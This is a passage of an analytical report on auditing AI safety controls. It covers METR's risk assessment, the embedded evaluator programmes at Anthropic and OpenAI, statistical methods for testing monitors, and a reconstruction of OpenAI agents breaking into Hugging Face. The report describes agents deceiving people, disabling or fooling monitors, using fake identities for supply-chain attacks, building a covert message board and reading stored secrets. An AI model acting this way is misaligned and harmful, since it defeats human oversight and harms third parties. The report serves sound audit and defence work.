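METR found that agents facing hard tasks "routinely" deceived people or overreached to finish the task or appear to have finished it. It knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken egregious action to gain long-term power.

The private reports make this collection more useful than one compiled from news coverage, but companies could only report what they had noticed. METR's challenges were deliberately difficult, so "routinely" doesn't give a rate for ordinary work. The two scales grade the agent's behaviour, but an audit of controls must also establish which barriers were absent, degraded, defeated or successful in each case.

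The opportunity for harmful behaviour depended on the controls. METR found that monitoring systems had caught many instances of such behaviour, but that their quality varied and they could be disabled or fooled. It considered monitoring of the chain of thought likely to work, because the most advanced models relied on written reasoning for hard tasks. Part of its evidence was that the models' design does not let them carry out long sequences of reasoning without writing them down. The companies also told METR that they had not intentionally trained this reasoning to look legible. An outsider with AAL-1 access would have to take such statements on trust.

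METR concluded that agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but could not have made it highly robust. They could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it running against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected this to change substantially within months.

This conclusion is more reassuring about the companies' ability to respond to a known problem than about whether they would notice one, since a small deployment might give nobody a reason to investigate.

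### A test of Anthropic's monitoring from the inside

The most direct evidence on a control came from a separate exercise that an Anthropic employee initiated. According to METR, one of its researchers spent three weeks attacking a subset of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. The researcher worked inside the company and acted as a misbehaving AI model.

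The researcher disabled or fooled monitors with modest effort. But the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also read the researcher's notes and brainstorming. A model has to do much of its planning in its chain of thought, where a monitor can read it, so METR concluded that these attacks would be very hard for current models.

The exercise is almost useless for estimating a probability of failure on demand (PFD). If the three weeks count as one trial with one failure, the exact 95% interval for the PFD runs from 2.5% to 100%. But one failure is enough to show that a weakness exists, and Anthropic could repair what the researcher found.

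METR's reassurance about current models holds only if the model writes down its plan in a form the monitor understands and the monitor receives that text. The second condition depends on monitoring coverage. OpenAI's coverage had gaps, and agents disabled parts of its monitoring. Both are reasons for caution, although they came to light months later and at a different company.

### What the companies could keep out of the report

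The participating companies had no right to approve the public report as a whole, which METR regards as a meaningful improvement. But when METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol model that June, it worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published account.

The companies still had considerable influence over the Frontier Risk Report. Any of them could leave silently at any point before approving the use of its non-public information. They could also redact or anonymise that information, and METR explicitly noted a redaction only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. The companies received a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor changes in response to their comments.

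METR acknowledges that its dependence on good relationships with the companies affected its work. It set a relatively high bar for challenging redactions, sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment, and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

The right to leave silently is the most worrying term, because a company with bad results has the strongest reason to use it. Readers know that four companies finished the pilot, but they would not know if a fifth had started and withdrawn. Avoiding comparisons between companies is also a drawback for an auditor, because customers and regulators need to know whose monitoring is worst if quality varies.

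METR says it stands by its conclusions despite these terms, and it tentatively planned a similar assessment for late 2026. It wants future assessments to have clearer standards for what companies must disclose to the assessor and to the public.

### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic

Most outside tests before 2026 examined the final version of a model shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, also points out that many risks depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every deployment, so a test of the model alone would miss them.

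In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed independent evaluators in the company. Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI, promised soon afterward that evaluators at his company would have "employee-like access".

Anthropic's first partner was the consulting firm Accenture. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will test models and their safeguards and assess alignment, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for this work.

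METR followed in October. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters report, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same system access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture. Anthropic cannot veto their findings on risks, incidents and practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR can publicly question the redactions without revealing what they cover.

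These terms belong to the highest of three tiers that Anthropic is developing:

- In the first tier, evaluators investigate a narrow question and need Anthropic's approval to publish.
- In the second, they receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can publicly challenge.
- In the third, they have employee-like access and similar publication rights to the second.

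SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, has first-tier access, according to NDTV, and is checking what Anthropic wrote about chemical and biological weapons in its August risk report. Anthropic has said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and publication rights afterwards. Accenture's arrangement is also at an early stage, with less access and weaker publication rights than METR's.

The label "embedded evaluator" is therefore not very informative by itself. A favourable report from an evaluator in the first tier would be much weaker evidence than one from the third, because Anthropic could have blocked an unfavourable one. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives a reasonable argument for some secrecy: details of Anthropic's safety work could help malicious actors or reveal commercial secrets. That justifies redactions, but it is a weaker argument for a right to block a whole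 report.

### Embedded assessors at OpenAI

OpenAI named four assessors in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* on 16 November 2026. Each has a specific job.

| Assessor | What it examines | Access | What it will publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert controls, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months; agreed models, training data, monitoring records and approved staff | Two reports |
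| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; separately, how well its monitors work | For the first assessment, samples of model versions, outputs and monitoring records from that run | Findings, after redaction |
| Transluce, an AI research group | How well OpenAI's own tests capture deception, manipulation and cheating for reward | Staff on site for six weeks | Insights for the public as well as OpenAI |
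| Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models | Problems that appear inside a model during training | Researchers working within OpenAI, using Goodfire's own tools | Some findings; the main audience is OpenAI's researchers |

OpenAI had only preliminarily agreed to let METR assess its monitors. That assessment would probably be the most useful of the four companies' projects for auditing controls, because it directly concerns how well the monitors work.

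Apollo's work has an unusually clear structure. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators should try to verify or falsify specific safety claims by the developer. At OpenAI it will examine four, which Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes:

1. Training did not reward subversion.
2. Strong tests do not bring it out.
3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
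4. Monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

An auditor would have to settle the fourth claim before relying on the third. If the monitoring records contain no attempts at subversion, either there were none or the monitors missed them, and the auditor can tell which only by settling the fourth claim. Apollo may still find attempts that OpenAI overlooked, which would immediately disprove the third claim.

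Apollo's access covers only agreed claims, models and periods, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. OpenAI can withhold information because of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but has agreed not to withhold it merely because it is unfavourable. The same principle applies to redactions in Apollo's reports, though OpenAI may remove evidence that a conclusion depends on. Apollo can then explain how the redaction affects the conclusion. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes this right to discuss its own limits publicly as an essential part of the agreement.

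A further restriction is that Apollo can publish information from conversations only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. For example, if an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was off for most of August, Apollo might be able to confirm this from gaps in the monitor's log. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The restriction protects OpenAI from published rumours, but it also means the public might learn only that OpenAI would not confirm something, without learning what the engineer said.

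### Critics of the OpenAI programme

Many safety researchers consider this far less than Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that the four assessors have very narrow scopes, only two seem able to talk to employees, and none can read the company's internal Slack messages. Employees whom OpenAI has not approved in advance can approach Apollo, but Apollo must involve OpenAI before having any substantive conversation with them.

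Von Arx argues that interviews reveal what an evaluator has missed. This is especially true for controls that are off without any alert, because an engineer may know about a workaround that appears in no document. That engineer might not mention it if the company will hear about the conversation first.

Recent dismissals have made these worries worse. OpenAI fired three safety employees in the autumn of 2026, and two of them believe they were fired for how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes their account and says they broke its rules on accessing and handling sensitive information, according to CNBC reporting relayed in Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Outsiders can't tell who is right, but either way, employees may become more cautious about talking to evaluators.

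OpenAI replies that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It says assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list, and that it is giving them deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, thinks OpenAI voluntarily allowed valuable investigations and chose credible partners for them, but that the programme plainly does not meet Altman's pledge.

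Both of his judgements seem right. METR can examine one training run in depth and may well find failures that OpenAI missed. But four separate projects with agreed scopes can miss problems that none of them covers, and an assessor that notices something outside its scope may have no right to investigate it.

### Who pays, and who chooses

Anthropic and OpenAI both choose their own evaluators. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly and is also discussing pilots with nonprofits, which would use their own money. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argues that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the companies they assess. Accenture would not meet that standard, because it has run a joint business group with Anthropic since December 2025.

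Accenture is large enough not to depend on Anthropic's fee. Their joint business is the greater concern, because a damaging report could cost Accenture sales elsewhere. Goodfire has a similar problem. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire turned the idea down. He thinks the refusal reflects well on Goodfire's motives, but that its project looks much like contract work.

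Brundage and colleagues recommend that AAL-2 auditors disclose their terms, draw revenue from several sources and observe a cooling-off period when moving between auditing and industry. At AAL-3, someone other than the audited company must pay the auditor. OpenAI's protocols include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods.

Funding evaluators independently of the company would remove only part of the pressure on them. They also depend on the company for access, as METR's account of its pilot shows, and a company that dislikes one report can decline to take part in the next evaluation. Brundage and colleagues therefore also propose an independent body to inspect the auditors, modelled on the one that oversees the auditors of American public companies.

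### Legal requirements and voluntary pledges

The embedded programmes are voluntary. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and other large technology companies signed an accord at the White House, pledging to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. ITPro reports that OpenAI presents its four assessments as support for that commitment. The accord is not legally enforceable, and it commits companies to less than Altman promised two weeks earlier, so a company could honour it without giving anyone employee-like access.

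State legislation could make audits regular. Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual audits from 2028. Two California bills from 2025 concern the auditors. SB 813, as introduced, would have let the state designate private bodies to certify developers' safety practices, and AB 1405 proposed that AI auditors enrol with the state.

A legal duty to undergo annual audits would remove a company's option to withdraw from auditing without saying so, which no voluntary scheme can fully do. How much the audits revealed about controls would still depend on the auditor's access. An auditor with AAL-1 access could visit every year and never learn that a monitor had been off for six weeks between visits.

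## Testing safeguards under controlled conditions

Serious misbehaviour by an AI agent may be too rare for an auditor to learn from real cases how well a control handles it. According to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra drew 34 serious flags in a simulation of 54,218 tasks, or about one for every 1,600 tasks. At this rate, an auditor who wanted 200 real cases would need about 320,000 tasks, and would still miss every case that nobody had flagged.

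In a controlled test, the testers create the demands on the control. They can plant violations for a monitor to find, ask experts to attack a classifier, or stage an emergency for the staff who respond to alerts. They know about every demand, so they can count the control's failures as well as its successes.

### Demand rate and failure rate

The amount of harm depends on two rates that are easy to confuse. The demand rate is how often a model does something that a control has to stop. The failure rate, or probability of failure on demand (PFD), is how often the control then fails to stop it. A test with the controls switched off measures only the demand rate.

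In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, set agents based on seven models a hacking challenge on simulated networks, in 122 runs. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute deliberately allowed internet access and turned off the developers' cyber classifiers to measure the models' full ability. In 10 runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations on the internet. In the most serious case, an agent running Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and used fake identities to press for its approval, which the project's maintainer refused.

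The overall rate of 8.2% combines very different results across models. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned action in 9 of its 43 runs (21%) and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35 (3%), while the other five models took none in their 44 runs. The runs were also not fully independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used. The task itself encouraged unsanctioned action. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed, and OpenAI notes that the agents had no explicit instructions on how they could use the internet. These figures can't show whether the classifiers would have stopped the agents.

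AISI researchers then built a simulated version that could not reach any real system. Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, had a language model write 100 scenarios likely to tempt an agent out of bounds, and ran each scenario five times. The agent faced a hard hacking challenge that earlier attempts had failed to solve, and internet access seemed to be on by accident. GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver malicious code to an outside project in 29% of runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6% (29.2% and 6.3% in Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to*, 2026). These rates are lower bounds, because some runs reached their length limit while the agent was still trying.

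The cyber classifiers were off again, so the test does not measure how much of this behaviour they would have blocked. Souly and colleagues think the classifiers would probably have blocked much of it.

Astra attempted the full attack in 26 of 50 runs on the ten scenarios that had most often led it to misbehave. After the researchers added one sentence to the instructions saying that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope, it attempted the full attack in 4 of 49 runs. The demand rate fell from 52% to 8%, although no barrier had changed.

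*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports a rate of 60% for Mythos 5 in a later round with eight models. When Mythos 5 gave up, it mostly cited practical obstacles rather than harm or scope, so its rate might be higher where an attack is easier. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built its own test to see whether a model with a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. That test ranks OpenAI's two models in the opposite order.

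| Test | What it counts | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues | Attempts to deliver malicious code to outsiders | 6.3% | 29.2% |
| Järviniemi and colleagues | The same | 7% | 32% |
| OpenAI, after Hugging Face | Going beyond the authorised target | 48% | 0% |
| Simulated tasks reported by Socket | Serious flags | 73 flags | 34 flags (0.06% of tasks) |

All of these results can be correct, because the tests use different tasks and count different things. The number of flags also depends on how well a person or system detected the misbehaviour, so it mixes a demand rate with a catch rate. An auditor should not apply any of these rates to a company's ordinary workload.

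Incident counts can be misleading unless they are separated into how often a control is needed and how often it fails. Suppose a company's agents behave as they did in AISI's September test, and its control fails on 10% of demands. With Sol, 0.63% of runs would cause harm. If the company then switches to Astra and improves the control until it fails on only 3% of demands, 0.88% of runs would cause harm. The incident rate would rise by 39% even though the control fails less than a third as often.

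### Planted violations for monitors

Testers insert staged violations into the traffic a monitor normally reads and measure the catch rate, which is the share of violations it flags. They also need harmless transcripts, ideally identical to the staged ones except for the violation, to measure the false-alarm rate, which is the share of harmless transcripts it flags. Without these, a monitor that flagged everything would look perfect. Testers can also run both sets through the previous monitor to see whether the new one is better.

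Suppose testers plant 200 violations and the monitor catches 170. The catch rate is 85%, with an exact 95% confidence interval from 79.3% to 89.6%. Halving the interval's width would take about 800 planted violations, because precision improves only with the square root of the number planted.

The catch rate (0.85) measures the detection step in the control chain. With the earlier illustrative figures for coverage (0.95), availability (0.99) and response (0.90), the control succeeds 72% of the time (0.95 × 0.99 × 0.85 × 0.90), so its probability of failure on demand (PFD) is 28%. If the other three figures are exactly right, the interval for the catch rate gives a success rate between 67% and 76%.

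These figures are rarely known precisely. Suppose the 90% figure for response comes from 18 successes in 20 drills, and the company is as unsure of its coverage as METR was of OpenAI's. The table shows the effect of changing the value for one step at a time while keeping the others at their original values.

| Uncertain step | Range for that step | Success of the whole control |
|---|---|---|
| Detection (170 of 200 planted violations) | 79% to 90% | 67% to 76% |
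| Response (18 of 20 drills) | 68% to 99% | 55% to 79% |
| Coverage (METR's estimate for OpenAI) | 75% to 94% | 57% to 71% |

This company would therefore learn more from running further drills, or from finding out which traffic its monitor receives, than from planting more violations.

The interval is also accurate only if the 200 violations are independent. Suppose the testers wrote 20 violations and made ten versions of each. If results for versions of the same violation are moderately correlated (0.3), the 200 provide about as much information as 54 independent ones: 200 / (1 + 9 × 0.3). The interval then widens to roughly 73% to 93%. AISI's five runs of each scenario may be correlated in the same way.

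Testers need many more harmless transcripts than violations, because even a low false-alarm rate produces many alerts when most traffic is harmless. Suppose this monitor wrongly flags 1% of harmless tasks and its workload resembles the simulation, which had 34 violations in 54,218 tasks. The monitor would raise about 29 genuine alerts and 542 false ones. At 15 minutes per alert, staff would spend about 143 hours reviewing them. For half the alerts to be genuine, the false-alarm rate would need to be about 0.05%. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than that, the monitor would need to process about 6,000 harmless tasks without a false alarm.

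### Expert attempts at misuse

Testers evaluate a classifier by having experts try to get dangerous help from the model and recording how many succeed within a fixed time. By the zero-failure bound, 59 independent experts would all have to fail before the developer could claim a PFD below 5% against people of that skill. For comparison, similar experts attempt the same tasks with the classifier turned off. If they also fail, the model may lack the knowledge or may refuse without the classifier, so the first group's failures are only weak evidence that the classifier works.

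If every system eventually fails, the time needed to break its safeguards is a more informative measure than the number of successful attempts. AISI had found some way round the safeguards of every system it tested, according to *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a December 2025 release from DSIT, Britain's science and technology ministry. Between model generations, the time AISI's experts needed to find a general way round a model's safety rules rose from minutes to several hours, a roughly 40-fold increase.

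Testers who stop too early can wrongly conclude that a product's safeguards work. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes a test that year of ChatGPT Agent, a deployed product that uses a computer on a user's behalf. Experts from CAISI, a US government centre for AI standards, found two vulnerabilities but at first thought OpenAI's other protections made them useless to an attacker. After further analysis, they got past those protections about half the time. A successful attacker could have controlled the computer systems the agent had access to in that session and impersonated the user on other websites.

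The 50% failure rate is for one attack by skilled people, so it doesn't apply to attacks in general. Its precision depends on the number of attempts. If five of ten attempts succeeded, the 95% confidence interval would be 19% to 81%, and if 50 of 100 did, it would be 40% to 60%.

Neither the 50% nor the 40-fold improvement measures how many harmless requests the safeguards block. A developer could make its safeguards harder to defeat by refusing more of these requests, so an auditor should also run a sample of ordinary requests through the same version and count the refusals.

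Outside testers often have little time. SecureBio had four working days to examine Astra, NPR reports, although a voluntary standard for evaluators says at least 20 are often necessary. SecureBio reduced the scope of its work. If testers find nothing in so little time, that is only weak evidence that an attacker with months to spend would also find nothing.

### Response drills

A drill measures how long staff take to stop a staged incident, and how often they do so within the time limit. Timing should start with the staged action, so that the result includes the time before anybody notices it. In July 2026, AISI ended all the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the first alert, but the unsanctioned behaviour had begun on 25 July, three days before the alert. Timing a similar drill from the alert would leave out those three days.

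The slowest response in a short series of drills is a poor guide to the worst case. Suppose the company wants to know the time within which staff finish 95% of responses. After 20 drills, there is a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) that every response was faster than that time. It takes 59 drills to bring that chance below 5%. A drill in which staff never stop the staged incident should count as a failure, because leaving it out would make the average response time look better.

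The comparison condition is the same drill run at another time or with advance notice. If staff take 8 minutes to respond when they expect a drill and 40 when they don't, 40 minutes is the figure to use. Real alerts are also a useful comparison, since a much faster response to staged alerts suggests that staff can tell the two apart.

A test of an agent's hacking ability cannot replace a drill with a security team. In December 2026, AISI reported that two OpenAI models had taken over a well-defended simulated network in every completed run, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). But the network had no security team or incident response. The median run took 15.4 hours with GPT-6.2 Astra and 42.6 hours with GPT-6 Astra, which might have given a team plenty of time to notice. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said the results were not evidence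 that a model could evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. A company could test this by running the same agent against its own responders on a simulated network.

### From test results to real use

Even researchers who doubt that test results carry over to real use see value in them. Alex Mallen of the nonprofit Redwood Research told NPR that the results can be very meaningful, and Conrad Stosz of Transluce counts them among the industry's best evidence about safety.

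Artificial test conditions usually weaken a good result more than a bad one. If a monitor misses obvious staged violations, the developer has a fault to repair, however unrealistic the test was. If the monitor catches them all, it could still miss real violations, which may be harder to spot.

Testing what a model does is also better than asking it. Järviniemi and colleagues put seven models back into simulated versions of the July incident. Six of them frequently continued the attack in situations where, when asked directly, they said it would harm real people.

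**Staged violations may be too easy to catch.** In the July incident, Mythos 5 described real people as simulated, often for bad reasons. For example, it concluded that a maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding tool. Anthropic had a similar incident with the same model, and Järviniemi and colleagues report that Anthropic's after-the-fact monitor would probably not have flagged it, because the model's reasoning would have made its actions look justified. Staged violations in which the agent openly admits wrongdoing would therefore overstate the catch rate. Testers can base staged violations on transcripts of real incidents and keep the model's excuses in. They can also ask reviewers to pick out the staged transcripts, and rewrite those transcripts if the reviewers do much better than chance.

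**Models may recognise the test.** This can raise or lower the measured demand rate. A model may attack because it thinks its surroundings are simulated and nobody will get hurt, or hold back because it thinks somebody is testing its behaviour. In the later AISI round, Astra stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated. Newer Anthropic models attacked much less than Mythos 5, and one, Opus 5.5, never did. But they were also much more likely to suspect a test of their behaviour, so Järviniemi and colleagues cannot tell how much the models had really improved.

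More realistic tests reduce this problem but can be dangerous. The July runs used the real internet, and real people became targets. For the September test, Souly and colleagues kept everything simulated and gave the simulator both tools to avoid mistakes and more chances to correct them. Astra still detected some errors and reported others that did not exist.

Planting violations avoids much of the difficulty, because testers can insert a finished transcript instead of making a model misbehave on cue. However, the monitor is often also a language model and might recognise that the transcript is staged.

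Two months after the ministry announced the 40-fold improvement, AISI published an automated technique for getting round the best-defended systems. A safeguard that holds for several hours against an expert working by hand may fail much sooner against someone with such a tool. Testers should be free to change their approach after each failure, as a real attacker would. They should repeat the test when a new kind of attack appears, and keep some test cases secret so that developers cannot tune a control to pass them.

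**Developers replace models after they are tested, so test results can become outdated.** In the September test, the rate of the most severe behaviour was 0% for GPT-5.5, 6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 29% for GPT-6 Astra. A company that planned for Astra using Sol's figure would have expected about a fifth as many demands as Astra's own figure implies. AISI made a similar mistake. It had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and admits that it did not revisit this judgement quickly enough.

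Developers can keep a standard set of planted violations and run it on every new version of the model or the monitor before release. They should add new cases each time, since a monitor may improve on the old ones simply because its developers have seen them. They should also record the exact configuration of each test, because auditors need it to catch configuration mistakes. OpenAI, for example, had to correct some of Astra's published scores on a health test because of a misconfigured evaluation.

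## Reconstructing the Hugging Face incident control by control

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents challenged several of the company's controls over about ten weeks, and some of the agents got into the production systems of Hugging Face, the platform for sharing AI models. Unlike in a controlled test, no testers decided which controls to challenge or when. The technical report that OpenAI published that August includes enough dates and decisions for an auditor to examine the controls one at a time.

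Most of the account comes from OpenAI, whose controls failed. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the agents' actions in detail, but checking OpenAI's report was outside its scope.

### The hacking test and its controls

ExploitGym, the test behind the incident, asks an agent to break into a program using one specified flaw. OpenAI had switched off its classifiers, as it usually does for hacking tests, and relied on isolation. Each agent worked in its own container, a separate computing environment, with no direct internet access.

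The agents still needed to install software, which they fetched from a package service inside OpenAI's research network. Like the gateway filter in the illustrative bow-tie, this service was meant to let approved software in and block everything else.

About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an OpenAI research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to work with other agents, and never meant to release it.

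### Warnings from May to early July

On 8 May, an agent in training received a spreadsheet task that depended on online files it could not access. It tried and failed to reach the internet through the package service, but left a file there. Four days later, another agent left a note on the service asking for a file it needed. Other agents found such notes and began leaving their own. At first they didn't have to bypass any controls to do this, because OpenAI had given them all the same login.

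On 26 May, agents reached the internet through the package service. Around the same time, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and noticed some forbidden internet access. OpenAI does not say what the team did in response, but concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led it to act earlier.

On 26 June, agents taking ExploitGym gained administrator rights over the package service. The next day, a security tool flagged unusual scanning inside the research network. Responders traced the scanning to an ExploitGym run and found that its agents were using the package service as a message board and a route to other systems. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

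The agents kept their access for another week, until their traffic overloaded the service and took it down late on 4 July. Another alert followed on 5 July, and this time responders discovered the administrator-level break-in. They took the service offline and revoked the agents' credentials. Early on 6 July they brought into use a rebuilt copy that had no shared login and blocked the known weak points. If the agents had generated less traffic, the break-in might have lasted longer.

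The leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents still did not know about the message board or understand its significance. Hacking evaluations resumed on 7 July.

### The intrusion and the response

Just after midnight UTC on 8 July, agents reached the internet through the rebuilt service, about 47 hours after staff put it into use. They soon had a new message board. On 9 July, the network controls blocked one agent's attempt to connect directly, so it went through the package service instead, using a previously unknown flaw. On 10 July, an agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials exposed in a public dataset and shared them with the others.

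Early on 11 July, a Hugging Face server disclosed internal data to an agent. By that afternoon, agents were running their own commands there. They eventually ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

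It is unclear whether any OpenAI control helped end the attack. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at once, including all eleven that METR identified as the main coordinators. METR thinks some external process probably killed them, but does not know what it was. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July.

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing that OpenAI's agents were responsible. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected its data.

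At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, OpenAI's security tool raised another alert, about a later episode in which agents were breaking into OpenAI's own research infrastructure. Responders began stopping the runs at 17:37. In the meantime, agents had read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys, and taken full control of a server.

Responders connected the agents to the Hugging Face break-in on 20 July, nine days after the company's server first disclosed internal data. They found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside platform, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the break-in.

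### Coding the controls

An investigator can give each control one of the four barrier codes (absent, degraded, defeated or successful) for a particular occasion. Detection needs two entries because it worked in June and failed in July.

| Control | Occasion | Code | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network isolation | 8–13 July | Defeated | It refused a direct connection, but agents got round it through the package service |
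| Shared package service | 8–13 July | Degraded | Agents had misused it since May; the repair blocked known routes but did not stop them from leaving messages |
| Production safeguards | 8–13 July | Absent | OpenAI ran the test without its classifiers, its production instructions or its automatic review of risky actions |
| Detection | 27 June | Successful | A tool flagged the scanning, and responders traced it to the right test |
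| Detection | 8–13 July | Degraded | OpenAI's timeline lists no alert; its monitoring of models' reasoning had concentrated on internal coding |
| Decision to stop | 27 June | Defeated | Staff knew about the message board and the route to other systems, but let the run continue |
| Shutdown | 19 July | Degraded | Staff began stopping runs 5 hours 34 minutes after the alert; OpenAI had no company-wide tool for halting a type of evaluation |
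| Escalation to leaders | 27 June to 7 July | Degraded | The leaders in charge of incident response did not know about the message board |

Some of these codes are debatable because OpenAI has not published the performance standards that applied at the time. If its standard for shutdown had been "within the same working day", the response on 19 July would have met the standard but still come too late, and the right code would be "defeated".

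The production safeguards were absent by design, so the isolation had to compensate. But it depended on a package service that agents had already taken over once.

The alert of 27 June matters most for an auditor. The tool detected the activity and the responders understood much of it, but nobody stopped the run, so the alert-and-stop barrier as a whole failed. An auditor who checked only whether the tool raised an alert would have recorded a success two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face.

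OpenAI's later 30-minute pause rule probably would have changed that decision if the alert had been severe enough to page staff, because the responders had already established that it was genuine. A more sensitive detector would not have changed it. On 19 July, if staff had been paged immediately, the same rule would have required a pause by about 12:33, about two hours before the agents read the stored secrets at 14:43.

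### OpenAI's claims about other controls

OpenAI argues that controls it was not using at the time would have made a large difference. It says a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym "can drop over 100x" with production instructions and a production harness (the software that connects a model to its tools). It also says the monitoring it had deployed by August would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach. Both claims may be true, but OpenAI published too little detail for others to check them.

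#### The hundredfold reduction

The first claim comes from preliminary experiments. One passage of the report credits ChatGPT's harness and another credits Codex's. The report does not give the number of runs, the rate without the production settings, or the model's name. Which model was used matters because OpenAI had stopped running the main research model by 25 July.

Measuring a small rate takes many runs. If 10% of runs without the production settings compromised infrastructure, a hundredfold reduction would bring the rate to 0.1%. By the zero-failure bound, it would take about 3,000 runs with no compromises to show with 95% confidence that the rate was no higher than that.

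Even a real hundredfold reduction might not prevent an incident. METR reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in these tests. Suppose 10,000 agents each have a 1% chance of breaking out, so that about 100 do. A hundredfold reduction lowers the expected number to one but still leaves a 63% chance that at least one agent breaks out. In July, a single agent could post what it had found for hundreds of others to use. But agents that found no message board might have given up sooner, so harm could also fall by more than a hundredfold.

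Instructions are also a weak barrier. ExploitGym's instructions already told agents to use only the specified flaw, and METR found that many agents recognised the attack on Hugging Face as out of scope and joined anyway. More explicit instructions can still help, but adding one sentence about scope in the UK AI Security Institute's simulated test produced only about a sixfold reduction, far short of a hundredfold.

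The claim is also more relevant to OpenAI's products than to its next hacking test. The company could keep the production instructions in such tests and switch off only the classifiers, although the results might then slightly understate what a model can do.

#### Replaying the incident through a monitor

An auditor can check the second claim with a replay test, which runs the records of a past incident through a control that was not in place at the time. For a monitor, the test has four steps:

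1. Fix the version of the monitor, so that nobody can adjust it after seeing the results.
2. Feed it the agents' records in their original order, giving it only what it could have seen at each moment.
3. Note when it first raises an alert that would page somebody, and what the alert tells that person.
4. Compare that time with the time of the harm.

The timing in OpenAI's claim is plausible. Agents reached the internet about 76 hours before Hugging Face's server first disclosed internal data, so the monitor had roughly 52 hours to raise an alert and still give more than a day's warning. Some agents also wrote quite openly about their discovery in their reasoning, and one called the message board "a covert mailbox among agents".

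But a replay can only show when the monitor would have paged somebody, not whether that person would have stopped the run. The people who investigated a real alert on 27 June did not stop the run. Auditors should therefore read OpenAI's claim as being about detection, not as a claim that the new system would have prevented the break-in.

Hindsight tuning is another problem. Once developers know how an incident unfolded, they can adjust a monitor until it catches that incident. A monitor that looks for agents leaving notes on a package service, for example, would do very well in this replay but might be useless in a different incident. OpenAI says it used hindsight to improve its searches of past runs for this kind of behaviour, but it does not say whether it also used hindsight to improve the monitor in its claim.

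The replay also counts as only one trial, despite containing more than a thousand transcripts, because the agents used the same service and copied one another's methods. After one success in one trial, the zero-failure bound on the monitor's probability of failure on demand (PFD) is 95%.

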